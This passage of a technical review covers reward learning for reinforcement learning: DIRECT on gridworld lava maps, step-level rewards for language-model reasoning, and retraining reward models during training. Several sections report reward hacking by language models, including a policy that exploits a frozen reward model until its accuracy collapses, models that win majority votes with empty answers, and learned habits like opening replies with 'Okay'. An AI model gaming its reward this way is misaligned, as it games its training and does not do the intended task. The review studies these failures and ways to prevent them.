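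With sparse rewards, all eight DIRECT runs came close to the optimum in under 650,000 steps. The other four algorithms stayed at about −100, so their agents mostly wandered until time ran out. Altmann and colleagues then tested the trained policies from both the dense and sparse versions. Every DIRECT policy reached the target and none touched lava. About half of the PPO policies reached it, as one would expect if PPO solved the dense version and failed the sparse one. Eight successes in eight runs is a good result, but the sample is small. A method that worked only 69% of the time would still succeed in all eight runs in one experiment out of 20.

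Discounting may explain why the baselines failed differently in the two versions. If the discount factor was 0.99, a common default, walking into lava after ten moves has a discounted return of about −55 in both versions. Wandering until the limit has a discounted return of −63 with dense rewards but −37 with sparse rewards, because the whole penalty of 100 points comes at the last step. An agent that can't find the target is therefore better off ending the attempt quickly in the dense version and delaying the end in the sparse one. Altmann and colleagues describe running into the nearest lava as a local optimum that the baselines failed to reach with sparse rewards, but on these numbers it has a lower return than wandering.

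"Sparse" also has a milder meaning here than on the board with one rewarded square. On that board, all failures had the same return, so a ranked buffer would have had nothing to go on before the first success. On the lava map, every attempt ends with an informative total, and even a slow success ranks above a slower one, so the buffer can use the ranking from the first rollout. Because the buffer ranks whole attempts, it makes little difference whether the points arrive along the way or at the end. The experiment is good evidence that DIRECT can deal with delayed rewards, but it provides little evidence about tasks where a random policy almost never receives any reward.

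The comparison with PPO is the most useful because DIRECT is PPO with a different reward, so any gain has to come from the buffer and the discriminator. The comparison with SIL is harder to interpret. Altmann and colleagues suggest that A2C and SIL failed because both learned from short rollouts, which would be a weakness of the underlying algorithm and not of self-imitation. Oh and colleagues had already combined their method with PPO, which would have been a fairer baseline. Altmann and colleagues also didn't compare DIRECT with its closest relative, the method of Guo and colleagues. The results therefore don't show whether DIRECT improves on earlier ways of learning from an agent's best attempts.

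### After the map changes

Altmann and colleagues then tested the trained policies on two altered maps, one where lava blocks the route that used to be shortest and another where the lava is unchanged but the target has moved. The best possible return on both maps is 40, which takes ten moves.

Without further training, every algorithm failed on the new maps. Average returns were between −100 and −50 on the map with the moved lava, and similar on the map with the moved target. DIRECT failed too, although all its policies had mastered the first map. Its learned reward plays no part once training stops, so it could not guide the agent on the new maps. The policies had also been trained on only one layout, where they could succeed without learning to head for the target wherever it was.

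Altmann and colleagues therefore trained all the policies for up to a million more steps on the new maps. With moved lava and dense rewards, every algorithm had settled at a return of about −50 after 400,000 steps, and only DIRECT then improved. In the January 2023 version, they reported that it reached an average return of about 10. In the workshop version four months later, they described the experiment the same way but reported about 30. In both versions, they wrote that DIRECT reliably found the target without touching lava. If so, its agents needed about 40 moves on average by the first figure and 20 by the second, when ten would have been enough. But an average near 30 could also include a failure, since seven perfect runs and one that still ended quickly in lava, with a return of −52, would average 28.5.

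PPO and DIRECT both started from policies that had solved the first map, and both received a reward at every step, but only DIRECT found a way around the lava. This is the best evidence that DIRECT helps an agent adapt. But when the target moved, PPO and DIRECT both learned to reach the new position with dense rewards, and PPO was slightly faster. DQN was also approaching it.

With sparse rewards, DIRECT did best on both maps. On the map where the lava had moved, SIL reached about 10 and the remaining algorithms stayed near −100. On the map where the target had moved, DQN came second. No algorithm reached optimal performance on either map.

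The sparse-reward results are hard to interpret as a test of adaptation because none of the baselines had learned the first map in that setting. SIL and DQN began retraining with policies that had never found the target, and each then did fairly well on one of the new maps. A failed policy may even be a better starting point than a successful one that strongly favors the old route. Training new agents from scratch on the altered maps would show whether earlier training helped or hurt, but Altmann and colleagues report no such comparison.

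They were surprised that DIRECT coped better with the moved lava when rewards were sparse than when they were dense. But if they kept the settings in the table above, the sparse version also gave the discriminator's score full weight and updated the discriminator a quarter as often. Either of these changes, or the timing of the reward, could explain the result.

A larger problem with treating these maps as examples of a shifting reward is that the agent's input is the whole grid, including the positions of the lava and the target. The reward rule is the same on all three maps, +50 for the target and −50 for lava. Only the layout changes, and the agent can see the new layout before its first move. In Khetarpal and colleagues' terms, nothing about the reward is hidden. DIRECT's agents never had to work out from their failures that the goal had moved, as an agent on the board with the swapping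 corners does. Their tests concern distributional shift, in which a trained system meets situations that its training data didn't include, and AI Safety Gridworlds presents the lava maps as a test of this.

The experimenters also knew when the change happened and started a new training phase then. They made only one change and didn't report whether the retrained agents could still solve the first map. So the results don't show how DIRECT would behave if the target moved repeatedly, or without warning in the middle of a run.

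Altmann, Ritz and colleagues (2025) published a longer account in a journal two years later, *Discriminative reward co-training*. They added continuous control tasks, in which actions are quantities such as forces instead of a choice between four moves, and examined the effect of DIRECT's settings. They concluded that the method is especially useful when rewards are sparse, when exploration is hard and when circumstances change.

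### Old successes that outrank new ones

DIRECT has no rule for removing steps from its buffer by age, so old successes can keep new ones out, as on the board when the goal moves. The best return is 42 on the first lava map but only 40 on the altered ones. If the buffer was full of eight-move successes when the map changed, even a perfect attempt on the new map could not enter it. Discounting doesn't change this, because the eight-move route still has a higher return than the ten-move one.

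On the board, where the goal is invisible, such a buffer would draw the agent back to the old corner. On the lava maps, the agent would probably get almost no learned reward, whatever it did. The layout is part of the state, so the discriminator could recognise every new step by the position of the lava or the target and score it near zero. It could also recognise new steps by their returns, since none of them could have a return of 42. Altmann and colleagues name vanishing rewards as a risk that needs more work, though they don't connect it with the change of map.

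Neither of the 2023 versions mentions emptying the buffer before retraining, but the results suggest that it didn't stay full of old successes. DIRECT adapted to the moved lava better with sparse rewards than with dense ones. If old successes had still filled the buffer, DIRECT should have done worse with sparse rewards, because the policy then depends entirely on the discriminator's score. With dense rewards, half of the environment's reward would still have reached the policy and could have taught it the new map.

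The simplest explanation is that the buffer was empty when retraining began. The published algorithm creates an empty buffer at the start of every run, so if Altmann and colleagues loaded the old policy into a new run, the old successes would have been cleared automatically. An empty buffer makes relearning much easier, because even a success that took 60 moves, with a return of −10, would rank above the agent's failures and give the discriminator a useful example. The same success would be useless in a buffer full of episodes with returns of 42.

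Two other explanations are possible. First, training stopped as soon as the average return reached 40, so the buffer may still have contained some slower attempts, which a good attempt on the new map could replace. Second, a neural network's scores tend to vary smoothly with its inputs. A discriminator that associates a return of 42 with the buffer may score a return of 38 higher than one of −100, even if neither has appeared in the buffer. The policy would then still receive some information about success despite the stale data.

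Altmann and colleagues defined two measurements that could settle the question. Buffer reward is the average reward of the attempts in the buffer, and buffer momentum counts how often new experience replaces old. If the old successes had stayed in the buffer after the change, buffer reward would have remained high while momentum fell to zero. If the buffer had been empty, buffer reward would have started low and risen as the agent learned. The paper gives no figures for either measurement on the altered maps.

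If the experimenters did clear the buffer, the tests show that DIRECT can learn a second map after someone deletes the data it stored from the first. This is useful when a person controls the change and knows when it happens. Otherwise, the algorithm needs a way to detect that its old successes no longer earn reward.

How badly a ranked buffer fails also depends on the direction of the change. Suppose an agent first learns the map with the moved target and then returns to the original map. Its old successes have a return of 40. An eight-move route on the original map returns 42 and can displace them, but a 12-move route returns only 38 and is rejected. The agent would therefore have to find an almost perfect route before the buffer could help. If the new rewards are much larger, say 100 points for the target, even inefficient successes displace the old ones. A test in which rewards rise after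 the change could therefore make the method look well suited to changing rewards in general.

For future work, Altmann and colleagues suggest ways to steer the buffer's momentum and to keep more varied attempts in it. Variety might help if the buffer happened to hold a few attempts that ended near the new target, but it would also have to keep those attempts regardless of how they rank by return.

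Other methods still rely on the same kind of ranking. *GenAI-Net*, a system that designs biomolecular networks, keeps a "hall of fame" of the highest-scoring designs it has found. It imitates one of them only if it beats the best design in the current batch. This works well with a fixed scoring rule, because old and new scores remain comparable. If the rule changed and the stored scores didn't, the comparison would favour old designs because of their outdated scores.

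In *Repetition as Reinforcement*, Yamani, Xing and colleagues have the agent repeat the actions of a high-reward episode in the environment, whereas earlier methods replay the stored record. They propose this as a way to learn from less experience, not as a response to changing rewards, but it might help with those too because each repetition produces a new return. If the target had moved since the first success, the repeated actions would no longer reach it, and the agent would find out after one attempt.

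## Turning final-answer checks into step-by-step rewards for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a maths problem, it may write thousands of tokens of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it states an answer. A program then checks the answer against an answer key or, for a coding problem, runs the model's code on tests, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The state is the question plus all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is zero until the last token.

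A common way to train on this reward is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO. The model answers the same question several times, and the advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if nine sound steps are followed by an arithmetic slip, the sound steps get −0.58 too. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens 66% of the time on a question that the model solves once in 20 attempts.

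A process reward model scores each step instead of only the final answer, so it can rank one wrong answer above another and show where a solution went wrong. These scores are hard to obtain. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) note in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that human labels are expensive and that automatic estimates need about ten times as many sampled solutions. It can also be unclear what counts as a good step, because a mistaken step may help by ruling out an approach.

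### AIRL-S: correct solutions as the reference

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AIRL-S*, get step scores from a discriminator. They start with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and 160,000 questions with checkable answers, most of them in maths. Training goes as follows:

1. The model attempts the questions, and chains that end in a correct answer go into a buffer.
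2. The model writes eight new chains for each question in a batch.
3. The discriminator learns to tell the buffer's chains from the new ones, one reasoning step at a time, given the question and the earlier steps.
4. The policy updates on a mixture of the discriminator's step rewards and the final-answer reward.
5. New correct chains join the buffer.

The discriminator has the structure that Fu and colleagues gave AIRL, so the reward for a step is f − log π, where f is a learned score and π is the policy's probability of writing that step. The policy maximises

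J = λJ_AIRL + (1 − λ)J_GRPO

with λ = 0.5. One consequence of the formula is that long steps start with an advantage. A step of 30 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has −log π = 3.2, and a step of 60 such tokens has 6.3. The score f has to learn to offset this difference. Jin and colleagues found that their method led to longer responses than GRPO alone and count this as a benefit, but some of the extra length may come from this term.

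Like DIRECT, AIRL-S uses the agent's own successes as the reference and mixes the discriminator's score with the outcome reward. But DIRECT ranks attempts by return, which can't separate correct chains in AIRL-S because they all have a reward of 1. Jin and colleagues remove "low-quality entries" from the buffer without defining low quality. Their buffer also fills much sooner than DIRECT's, because a pretrained model can already answer many of the questions. Pretraining doesn't help with questions the model can't answer. The published algorithm draws its training questions from the buffer, so a question with no correct chain at the start would never come up again.

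The trained model averaged 57.5% over eight benchmarks in maths, science and coding, up from 48.9% before training. Much of this gain doesn't depend on the discriminator. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the original model scored 72.0%, GRPO with only the final-answer reward reached 76.6%, and the mixture reached 80.2%. With λ = 1, where the answer key is used only to select which chains enter the buffer, the score was 79.4%. On a set of short programming tasks, λ = 1 scored 80.7%, slightly below the 81.6% for the final-answer reward alone.

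The learned reward can also choose among finished solutions. Jin and colleagues used it to pick answers from 64 attempts by a weaker model that they hadn't trained, and the score on MATH500 rose from 28.6% to 46.6%. Other process reward models did nearly as well, at 42.2% to 44.2%.

### Judging slices of reasoning

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, use a second language model as the discriminator. They cut each chain at line breaks and at words such as "Wait" or "Therefore", then merge the pieces into slices of about 320 tokens. For each slice, the discriminator writes a brief analysis and then a yes or no on whether the logic is sound. The reward for the model that does the reasoning, the reasoner, is

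R = R_answer + R_slices

where R_answer is 1 or 0 and R_slices is the share of slices that got a yes. A wrong answer with nine sound slices out of ten earns 0.9, and one with three earns 0.3, so GRPO has something to learn from even if the whole group is wrong.

The discriminator trains alongside the reasoner and has two rewards of its own. The first, weighted 1, is for telling the reasoner's slices from reference slices. The second, weighted 0.5, is for verdicts that agree with whether the final answer was correct. These rewards conflict, for example, when the reasoner writes a sound slice on the way to a correct answer, because the first favours a "no" verdict and the second favours a "yes".

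This method needs labeled slices and reference slices as well as an answer key. Before joint training, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini label slices from a tenth of the training set, then trained the discriminator on those labels. The reference slices apparently come from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the method raised the score of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model from 54.0% to 61.3%, a gain of 7.3 points. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model gained 10.0 points, from 43.7% to 53.7%. Both were distilled models, meaning that they had already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. These gains are over the models before reinforcement learning, and for the Qwen model Liu and colleagues also show how much each component added:

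| Training of the Qwen model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 54.0% |
| Final-answer reward only | 56.3% |
| With an off-the-shelf critic, kept fixed | 56.7% |
| With their pretrained discriminator, kept fixed | 58.6% |
| With the discriminator trained jointly | 61.3% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore accounts for 2.3 of the 7.3 points, and joint training for the last 2.7. The exam has only 30 problems, so 2.7 points is less than one problem, although each score is an average over 30 evaluations. The increase in training time was small, from 16 to 19 hours.

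Slice length made a large difference. Slices of 160 tokens gave 57.4%, perhaps because few contained an error. Slices of 1,120 tokens, nearly all of which contained an error, gave 56.5%.

The discriminator scores each slice separately, but the reasoner's reward uses only the average of these scores, and GRPO applies it to every token in the chain. So a faulty slice in a good chain gets as much credit as the sound slices around it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that averaging dilutes the credit for individual steps. Their method mainly helps by ranking whole chains more finely.

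Another of their experiments shows that a discriminator can easily teach style. They trained one to tell the reasoning of Google's Gemini from DeepSeek's, then used it to train a reasoner that never saw Gemini's text. Human experts could distinguish the reasoner's text from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before training and 55.9% afterwards, which is close to guessing. The imitation was deliberate here, but a discriminator meant to reward sound reasoning can pick up the same differences in style.

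### Learning from known failures

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator's training data to make style less useful. Their method, Reasoning AIRL, starts from solutions by people or by language models and has no separate answer checker. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) sets up a similar game between a discriminator and a policy for agents that have only demonstrations. Fanconi and colleagues sort solutions into two buffers:

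- The positive buffer holds the expert solutions and any solution by the policy that reaches the expert's answer.
- The negative buffer holds the policy's other solutions and expert solutions with deliberate errors, such as a flipped sign or an altered number.

Both buffers contain text by the expert and by the policy, so the label can no longer be inferred from authorship. In a trial with a smaller model on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, sorting by answer gave 56% accuracy, compared with 31% for sorting by author, as GAIL does. The deliberate errors added at most two points to accuracy, but the reward depended less on formatting with them.

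Fanconi and colleagues update the discriminator three times for each policy update. Its reward, log D − log(1 − D), can apply to only the last token, every fifteenth token or every token. They average the rewards over each chain and give every token the same advantage, so this method, too, only ranks whole chains.

Fanconi and colleagues tested three models on three sets of questions. The baseline was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the expert's text, much like behavioural cloning. The last-token version beat it in seven of nine cases, with the largest gains on GSM8K. Scoring every token was less reliable. Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% on GSM8K with the last-token reward but only 38.4% with the every-token reward. They attribute this to the discriminator's errors on individual tokens, which make the policy's reward noisier.

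Scores for every token were more useful for finding mistakes. When Fanconi and colleagues inserted one error into a correct solution, the sharpest fall in reward came within one token of it in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 12% by chance. However, the inserted errors were operator swaps and changed numbers, the same kinds of error the discriminator had trained on.

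If the expert's answers are right, matching them is much the same as using an answer key, even though Reasoning AIRL is described as free of external verifiers. Rewarding correct answers directly also beat every version of Reasoning AIRL in all nine cases. The method is therefore mainly of interest where there are worked solutions but no reliable way to check a new answer.

### An adversary that writes errors

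Corrupting solutions by fixed rules produces the same kinds of mistake over and over. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train a language model to write the errors. Their generator takes a correct step from a worked solution and rewrites it, and the reward model labels the result correct or incorrect. A rule-based program compares the rewritten step with the original to establish the true label. The two models then get these rewards:

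| Outcome | Generator | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step, labelled correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong step, labelled incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Step still correct, labelled correct | −1 | +1 |
| Step still correct, labelled incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The two models take turns, with five updates each. The reward model's data are half original steps and half errors from current and past versions of the generator. In a problem about a die whose faces change after the first roll, the generator at first just miscounted the odd faces. Later it calculated the two conditional probabilities correctly but averaged them without weighting them, getting 1/4 instead of 2/9.

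The solver, the model that people want to improve, is separate from the generator and is used only after the reward model has finished training, so the reward doesn't adapt to the solver's mistakes. Juneja and colleagues first used the reward model to guide four solvers as they wrote. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the best earlier process reward model, but the individual scores they list give an average gain of 2.3.

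They then used it to train Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. Accuracy on MATH500 was 80.0% with the final-answer reward alone, 83.0% with the best earlier process reward model added, and 86.8% with theirs added instead. The step reward here was the sum of the probabilities that each step was correct. This favours long solutions, because ten doubtful steps at 0.5 earn more than five good ones at 0.9. GAIL's reward favours long episodes in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a related criticism, that adding up imperfect step scores magnifies their errors and lets a model exploit steps that score too highly.

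### PRIME: step scores from a whole-answer classifier

Cui and colleagues' method, PRIME, is the main alternative to training a discriminator against reference solutions. It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which showed that a model trained only on whole-answer labels can also score steps if its reward has the form

r(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here y is a complete answer, π_φ is a language model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the scale. Training raises r(y) for correct answers and lowers it for wrong ones. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and each token's share of the reward is

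r(y_t) = β log [π_φ(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t)]

where y_<t stands for the question and the tokens before y_t. If the frozen model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the trained one gives it 0.3, the token earns 0.41β. If the trained model gives it 0.1, it earns −0.69β. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) groups such methods as implicit, because nobody labels the steps. The labels constrain only the total for each answer, so the split between tokens has to come from patterns across many answers. Even so, *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports that adding step labels brought no further improvement.

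In each round of PRIME, the policy answers each question four times and a checker grades the answers. The algorithm keeps only questions that received both right and wrong answers. It then computes the token rewards, updates π_φ on the new grades and trains the policy on the token rewards and final grades. Using grades as labels avoids a problem with GAIL's labels, because a correct answer by the policy counts as a success regardless of whose style it resembles. But when every answer to a question is wrong, PRIME discards the question, whereas Liu and colleagues' discriminator could still rank the attempts.

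Cui and colleagues report that PRIME learned 2.5 times as efficiently as training on final answers alone and performed 6.9% better. Jin and colleagues also ran PRIME on their own starting model. PRIME averaged 50.2% and AIRL-S 55.3% across AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC, another set of competition questions. About two-thirds of the difference came from AIME, where AIRL-S solved eight of the 30 problems and PRIME solved five.

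### How much the step rewards add

Most of the headline gains compare a trained model with an untrained one. A better baseline is the same model trained by reinforcement learning on the final-answer reward alone:

| Method | Model and test | Before training | Final-answer reward only | With the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL-S | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 72.0% | 76.6% | 80.2% |
| PRIME, as run by Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 72.0% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
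| Generative Adversarial Reasoner | Distilled Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 | 54.0% | 56.3% | 61.3% |
| Adversarial process reward model | Gemma-3-12B, MATH500 | 76.8% | 80.0% | 86.8% |
| Reasoning AIRL, last token | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | – | 89.0% | 85.8% |

In the first four rows, the learned reward adds 1.8 to 6.8 points over the answer check alone. The rows don't show which method is best, because the models, tests and extra supervision differ. One method also used o4-mini's judgments and another used worked solutions, neither of which an answer key contains. Step rewards aren't necessary for strong reasoning, either. Cui and colleagues observed in early 2025 that the leading models relied mainly on final-answer rewards and had not yet improved meaningfully through dense rewards.

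### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer check doesn't test whether the reasoning was sound. On a multiple-choice question with ten options, a model that guesses eight times has a 57% chance of being right at least once. In AIRL-S, a chain of reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck enters the buffer as a positive example, and the discriminator then rewards similar steps.

PRIME's labels have the same weakness. So does the Generative Adversarial Reasoner's reward for agreeing with the final answer, which Liu and colleagues call noisy for this reason. Fanconi and colleagues also acknowledge that checking for a match with the expert's answer can miss hidden errors.

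The adversarial process reward model is less exposed to errors hidden by a correct final answer, because its labels come from comparing individual steps. In an example from Juneja and colleagues, a solver evaluated (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1 by cancelling x − 1 from the top and bottom. This gave the expected answer, 5, but cancelling at x = 1 means dividing by zero. Their model flagged the step, while the best earlier model accepted it. However, their model accepted another flawed solution, which applied Jensen's inequality to a function that isn't concave over the whole relevant range.

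The main benchmarks grade only final answers, so higher scores are better evidence of more correct answers than of sounder steps.

### A fixed answer key

In all of these experiments, the correct answers stayed the same throughout training. Old successes in the buffer may have come from an earlier policy, but they couldn't mislead the model the way walks to the old corner mislead an agent after the goal moves. The results are therefore evidence about sparse rewards, but not about changes in the true reward.

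The methods would probably respond differently if a software library update caused programs that used to pass the tests to fail. AIRL-S would keep the old programs as positive examples unless its pruning removed them. Reasoning AIRL keeps only the 50 most recent batches, but the expert solutions return in every new batch and determine which answers count as a match, so it would keep training the policy to write the old code. PRIME has no buffer of old successes and fits its reward model to the latest grades, so it would probably adapt soonest, provided the policy still wrote some programs that passed. If every program failed, PRIME would discard the question and learn nothing from the change.

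## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

A reward model can become less accurate as the policy changes, even if the true reward stays the same. The model is trained on outputs from earlier policies and is usually most accurate on similar outputs. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards outputs that the model scores highly, including outputs unlike any in its training data.

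Training selects for the reward model's errors on the new outputs, so these errors don't average out. Suppose a policy writes 100 answers of equal quality, and the reward model's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring answer will be overrated by about 2.5 points on average. A policy that trains on this answer becomes more likely to repeat whatever caused the error.

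Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, showed how badly this can end. Their reward model receives a maths problem, the correct answer and a response, and judges whether the response is correct. It was right 89.4% of the time on a benchmark of such judgements. They kept it frozen while they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, on its scores. After about 120 steps, the average reward shot up to nearly 1 and accuracy on test problems collapsed. The language model averaged about 55% over five maths benchmarks before training and 29% afterwards. (Their table gives the final average as 38.9%, which doesn't match the five scores it lists.)

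### Updating the model and its old scores

The usual remedy is to retrain the reward model during the run:

1. The policy produces new outputs.
2. A person, a program or another model labels them.
3. The reward model trains on the new labels.
4. The policy trains on the updated model's scores, and the cycle repeats.

Christiano and colleagues ran this loop with human comparisons in 2017. Researchers call the language-model version iterative reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

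When the reward model is retrained, the rewards in an agent's stored experience go out of date. Each stored step keeps the reward that the model gave it at the time, so after several updates the store contains rewards from several different models. If an early model gave a robot's stumble 0.8 and the current one would give it 0.1, the agent still learns from the 0.8. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a method for training simulated robots from pairwise comparisons, fixes this by recomputing the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes. The agent can then keep reusing old experience without people having to repeat their comparisons.

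Relabelling replaces stale scores, but the new scores are only as accurate as the current reward model. Improving that model requires new labels, and recent methods differ mainly in where they get them.

### Labels from an answer checker

Hong and colleagues' own method, Cooper, retrains the reward model at every step with the help of Math-Verify, a program that compares a response with the answer key. On a set of maths responses, 345 of the 360 that the program accepted were correct, or 96%. But it also rejected 204 of the 549 correct responses, because it often can't find an answer in an unusual format. Cooper therefore labels the policy's responses as correct if the program accepts them, but doesn't assume that the rejected ones are wrong.

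For each question, the policy writes 16 responses and trains on the reward model's scores for them. Cooper then picks one response that the program accepts. A language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, and the program checks that the new answer is wrong. The reward model trains to score the original above the rewrite. If the program accepts none of the 16, the reward model does not train on that question.

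With Cooper, the Qwen model averaged 58.0% on the five benchmarks, compared with 57.5% with Math-Verify alone as the reward. For a small Llama model, the averages were 42.7% and 42.2%. So retraining prevented the collapse, but the learned reward raised the average by only half a point over Math-Verify, a simple rule that didn't collapse either.

The retrained reward model's benchmark accuracy stayed at around 89.7%, almost the same as the frozen model's, so accuracy on a fixed test set did not show which model a policy could exploit. Why Cooper's training pairs protect the model is also unclear. The wrong responses are rewrites of correct ones, so they may not resemble the outputs that fooled the frozen model. Perhaps it helps that the two responses in each pair are in the policy's current style and differ mainly in whether the answer is right.

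### Labels from the models themselves

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang et al., 2025) retrains the reward model for general chat, where no answer key exists, without new human labels. The policy first trains on pairs of its own answers that the reward model has ranked. The old and new versions of the policy then answer a fresh set of prompts, and the algorithm labels the new version's answer as the better one. The reward model trains on these labels.

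The labels are right only if the policy improved, and the algorithm's only evidence for that is the old reward model's scores. Shi and colleagues added two safeguards. Training stops unless the new policy's answers outscore the old policy's on at least 60% of 2,000 test prompts. The algorithm also discards a pair if the new answer scores much lower than the old one. Both safeguards rely on the same reward model, so they add no outside information. The labels can still correct that model in close cases, where it scores the older answer slightly higher but the label marks the new one as better.

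Shi and colleagues tested Mutual-Taught on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with about 60,000 prompts. On AlpacaEval-2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. A similar method with a frozen reward model reached 47.2%, even though it used a third of the data that Mutual-Taught set aside for the reward model. The reward model's score on a standard benchmark also rose, from 84.7% to 87.0%, with nearly all of the gain in the reasoning category.

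When Shi and colleagues divided the policy's prompts into four smaller rounds, the win rate rose to 44.9% in the third round but fell to 40.3% in the fourth. The reward model still scored the fourth policy's answers above the third's 57.7% of the time. With a 50% cut-off, they would have accepted the worse policy and labelled its answers as improvements. The 60% cut-off stopped training in time, but they had chosen it with the first round's win rate of 63.5% in mind, and another model or dataset might need a different one.

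For questions with one right answer, a model can also produce labels by voting. It answers each question several times, and answers that match the majority earn a reward. This works until the policy learns to win the vote by giving the same answer to every question. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model trained this way correctly calculated 109 + 33 = 142 and then gave 0 as its final answer.

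Their method has no separate reward model, but the majority answer does the same job and also changes as the policy changes. To make empty agreement harder, they take the majority from somewhere other than the answers being scored. One version uses a larger model to rephrase each question, and the majority answer to each wording becomes the label for the other. Another version takes the vote among answers from a teacher, a copy of the policy that changes slowly:

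θ_teacher ← αθ_teacher + (1 − α)θ_policy

Here θ stands for a model's parameters, and α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. A third version combines the teacher with rephrasing. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with eight billion parameters, on about 14,000 maths questions:

| Source of the reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4% | 27.8% | 3.8% |
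| Answer key | 86.6% | 87.2% | 24.6% |
| Majority vote | 78.6% | 91.7% | 11.3% |
| Rephrased questions | 78.4% | 88.0% | 11.9% |
| Slow teacher | 80.6% | 94.0% | 16.4% |
| Slow teacher and rephrased questions | 81.6% | 92.3% | 17.7% |

On GSM8K, every method that trained without an answer key did better than training with one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K's primary-school problems are easy enough for the model to learn without correct labels. On the much harder AIME problems, training with the answer key did much better.

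The rephrasing version was stable on another set of questions but collapsed on this one, while the teacher version was stable on both. A teacher that never changed did worse, scoring 78.0% on MATH500, because its labels didn't improve as the policy did. But a teacher that is updated to follow the policy will eventually pick up the policy's mistakes too. With α at 0.99, it absorbs half of a sudden change in the policy's parameters within 69 steps, while at 0.9999 this takes about 6,900 steps, far longer than these runs lasted.

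### Penalties written during training

Creative writing and counselling have neither an answer key nor a majority answer. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the reward model frozen and subtract penalties that a language model writes during the run. Every five steps, a large model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time, and the algorithm drops a penalty once it no longer applies to any of the sampled answers. A smaller model checks every answer against the current list, so the reward at step t is

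r_t = r_RM − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

They call the method Dynalize. For counselling, they used a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences and measured quality with MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations. With the reward model alone, the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while the learned reward kept rising. With Dynalize, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. On a creative writing benchmark, the final scores were 54.8 without penalties and 60.5 with them. The penalties came from GLM 5.2, which also graded the MindEval conversations. This might have favoured a policy trained on those penalties, but grading with Kimi-K3 instead gave much the same result.

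The habits were often trivial. Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies ended up beginning with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. One such reply is harmless, and a reward model that scores replies one at a time can't detect the repetition. Baldo and colleagues also tried training on whole conversations to give the reward model access to the policy's earlier replies, but the policy still learned to exploit the reward model.

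They then tested whether they could use the list of habits to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 pairs of replies, each with a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalties and another that triggered at least one, and added them to the original 30,000 training examples. The reward model's test accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6% after retraining. When they trained a new policy on the retrained model, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the learned reward kept rising, and most of the new policy's bad habits were different from the old ones.

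This is evidence against a single round of repairs. It is weaker evidence against continual retraining, because Baldo and colleagues froze the repaired model before training the new policy. They also collected no new judgements from psychologists for the new pairs, and instead used the old reward model and the list of penalties to decide which reply was better.

### How a policy shapes its future reward

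Retraining the reward model at every step can fail too, even if every label is correct. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) attributes this to standard policy updates, which treat the reward model as fixed even though the policy's outputs become its next training data.

Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the average learned reward, minus a penalty for straying from the starting model, and L(θ, φ) is the reward model's error on the policy's outputs. Retraining picks the φ that makes this error smallest, written φ*(θ) because it depends on what the policy produces. Once the reward model has caught up, the policy's score is

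F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

Changing θ affects F in two ways, and the chain rule separates them:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ)

The term ∂J/∂θ is the usual policy gradient. The rest is what Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term, which measures how the policy's score will change because its outputs alter the reward model. To calculate it, they use the fact that ∂L/∂φ is zero after retraining, whatever θ is. Differentiating this condition with respect to θ gives

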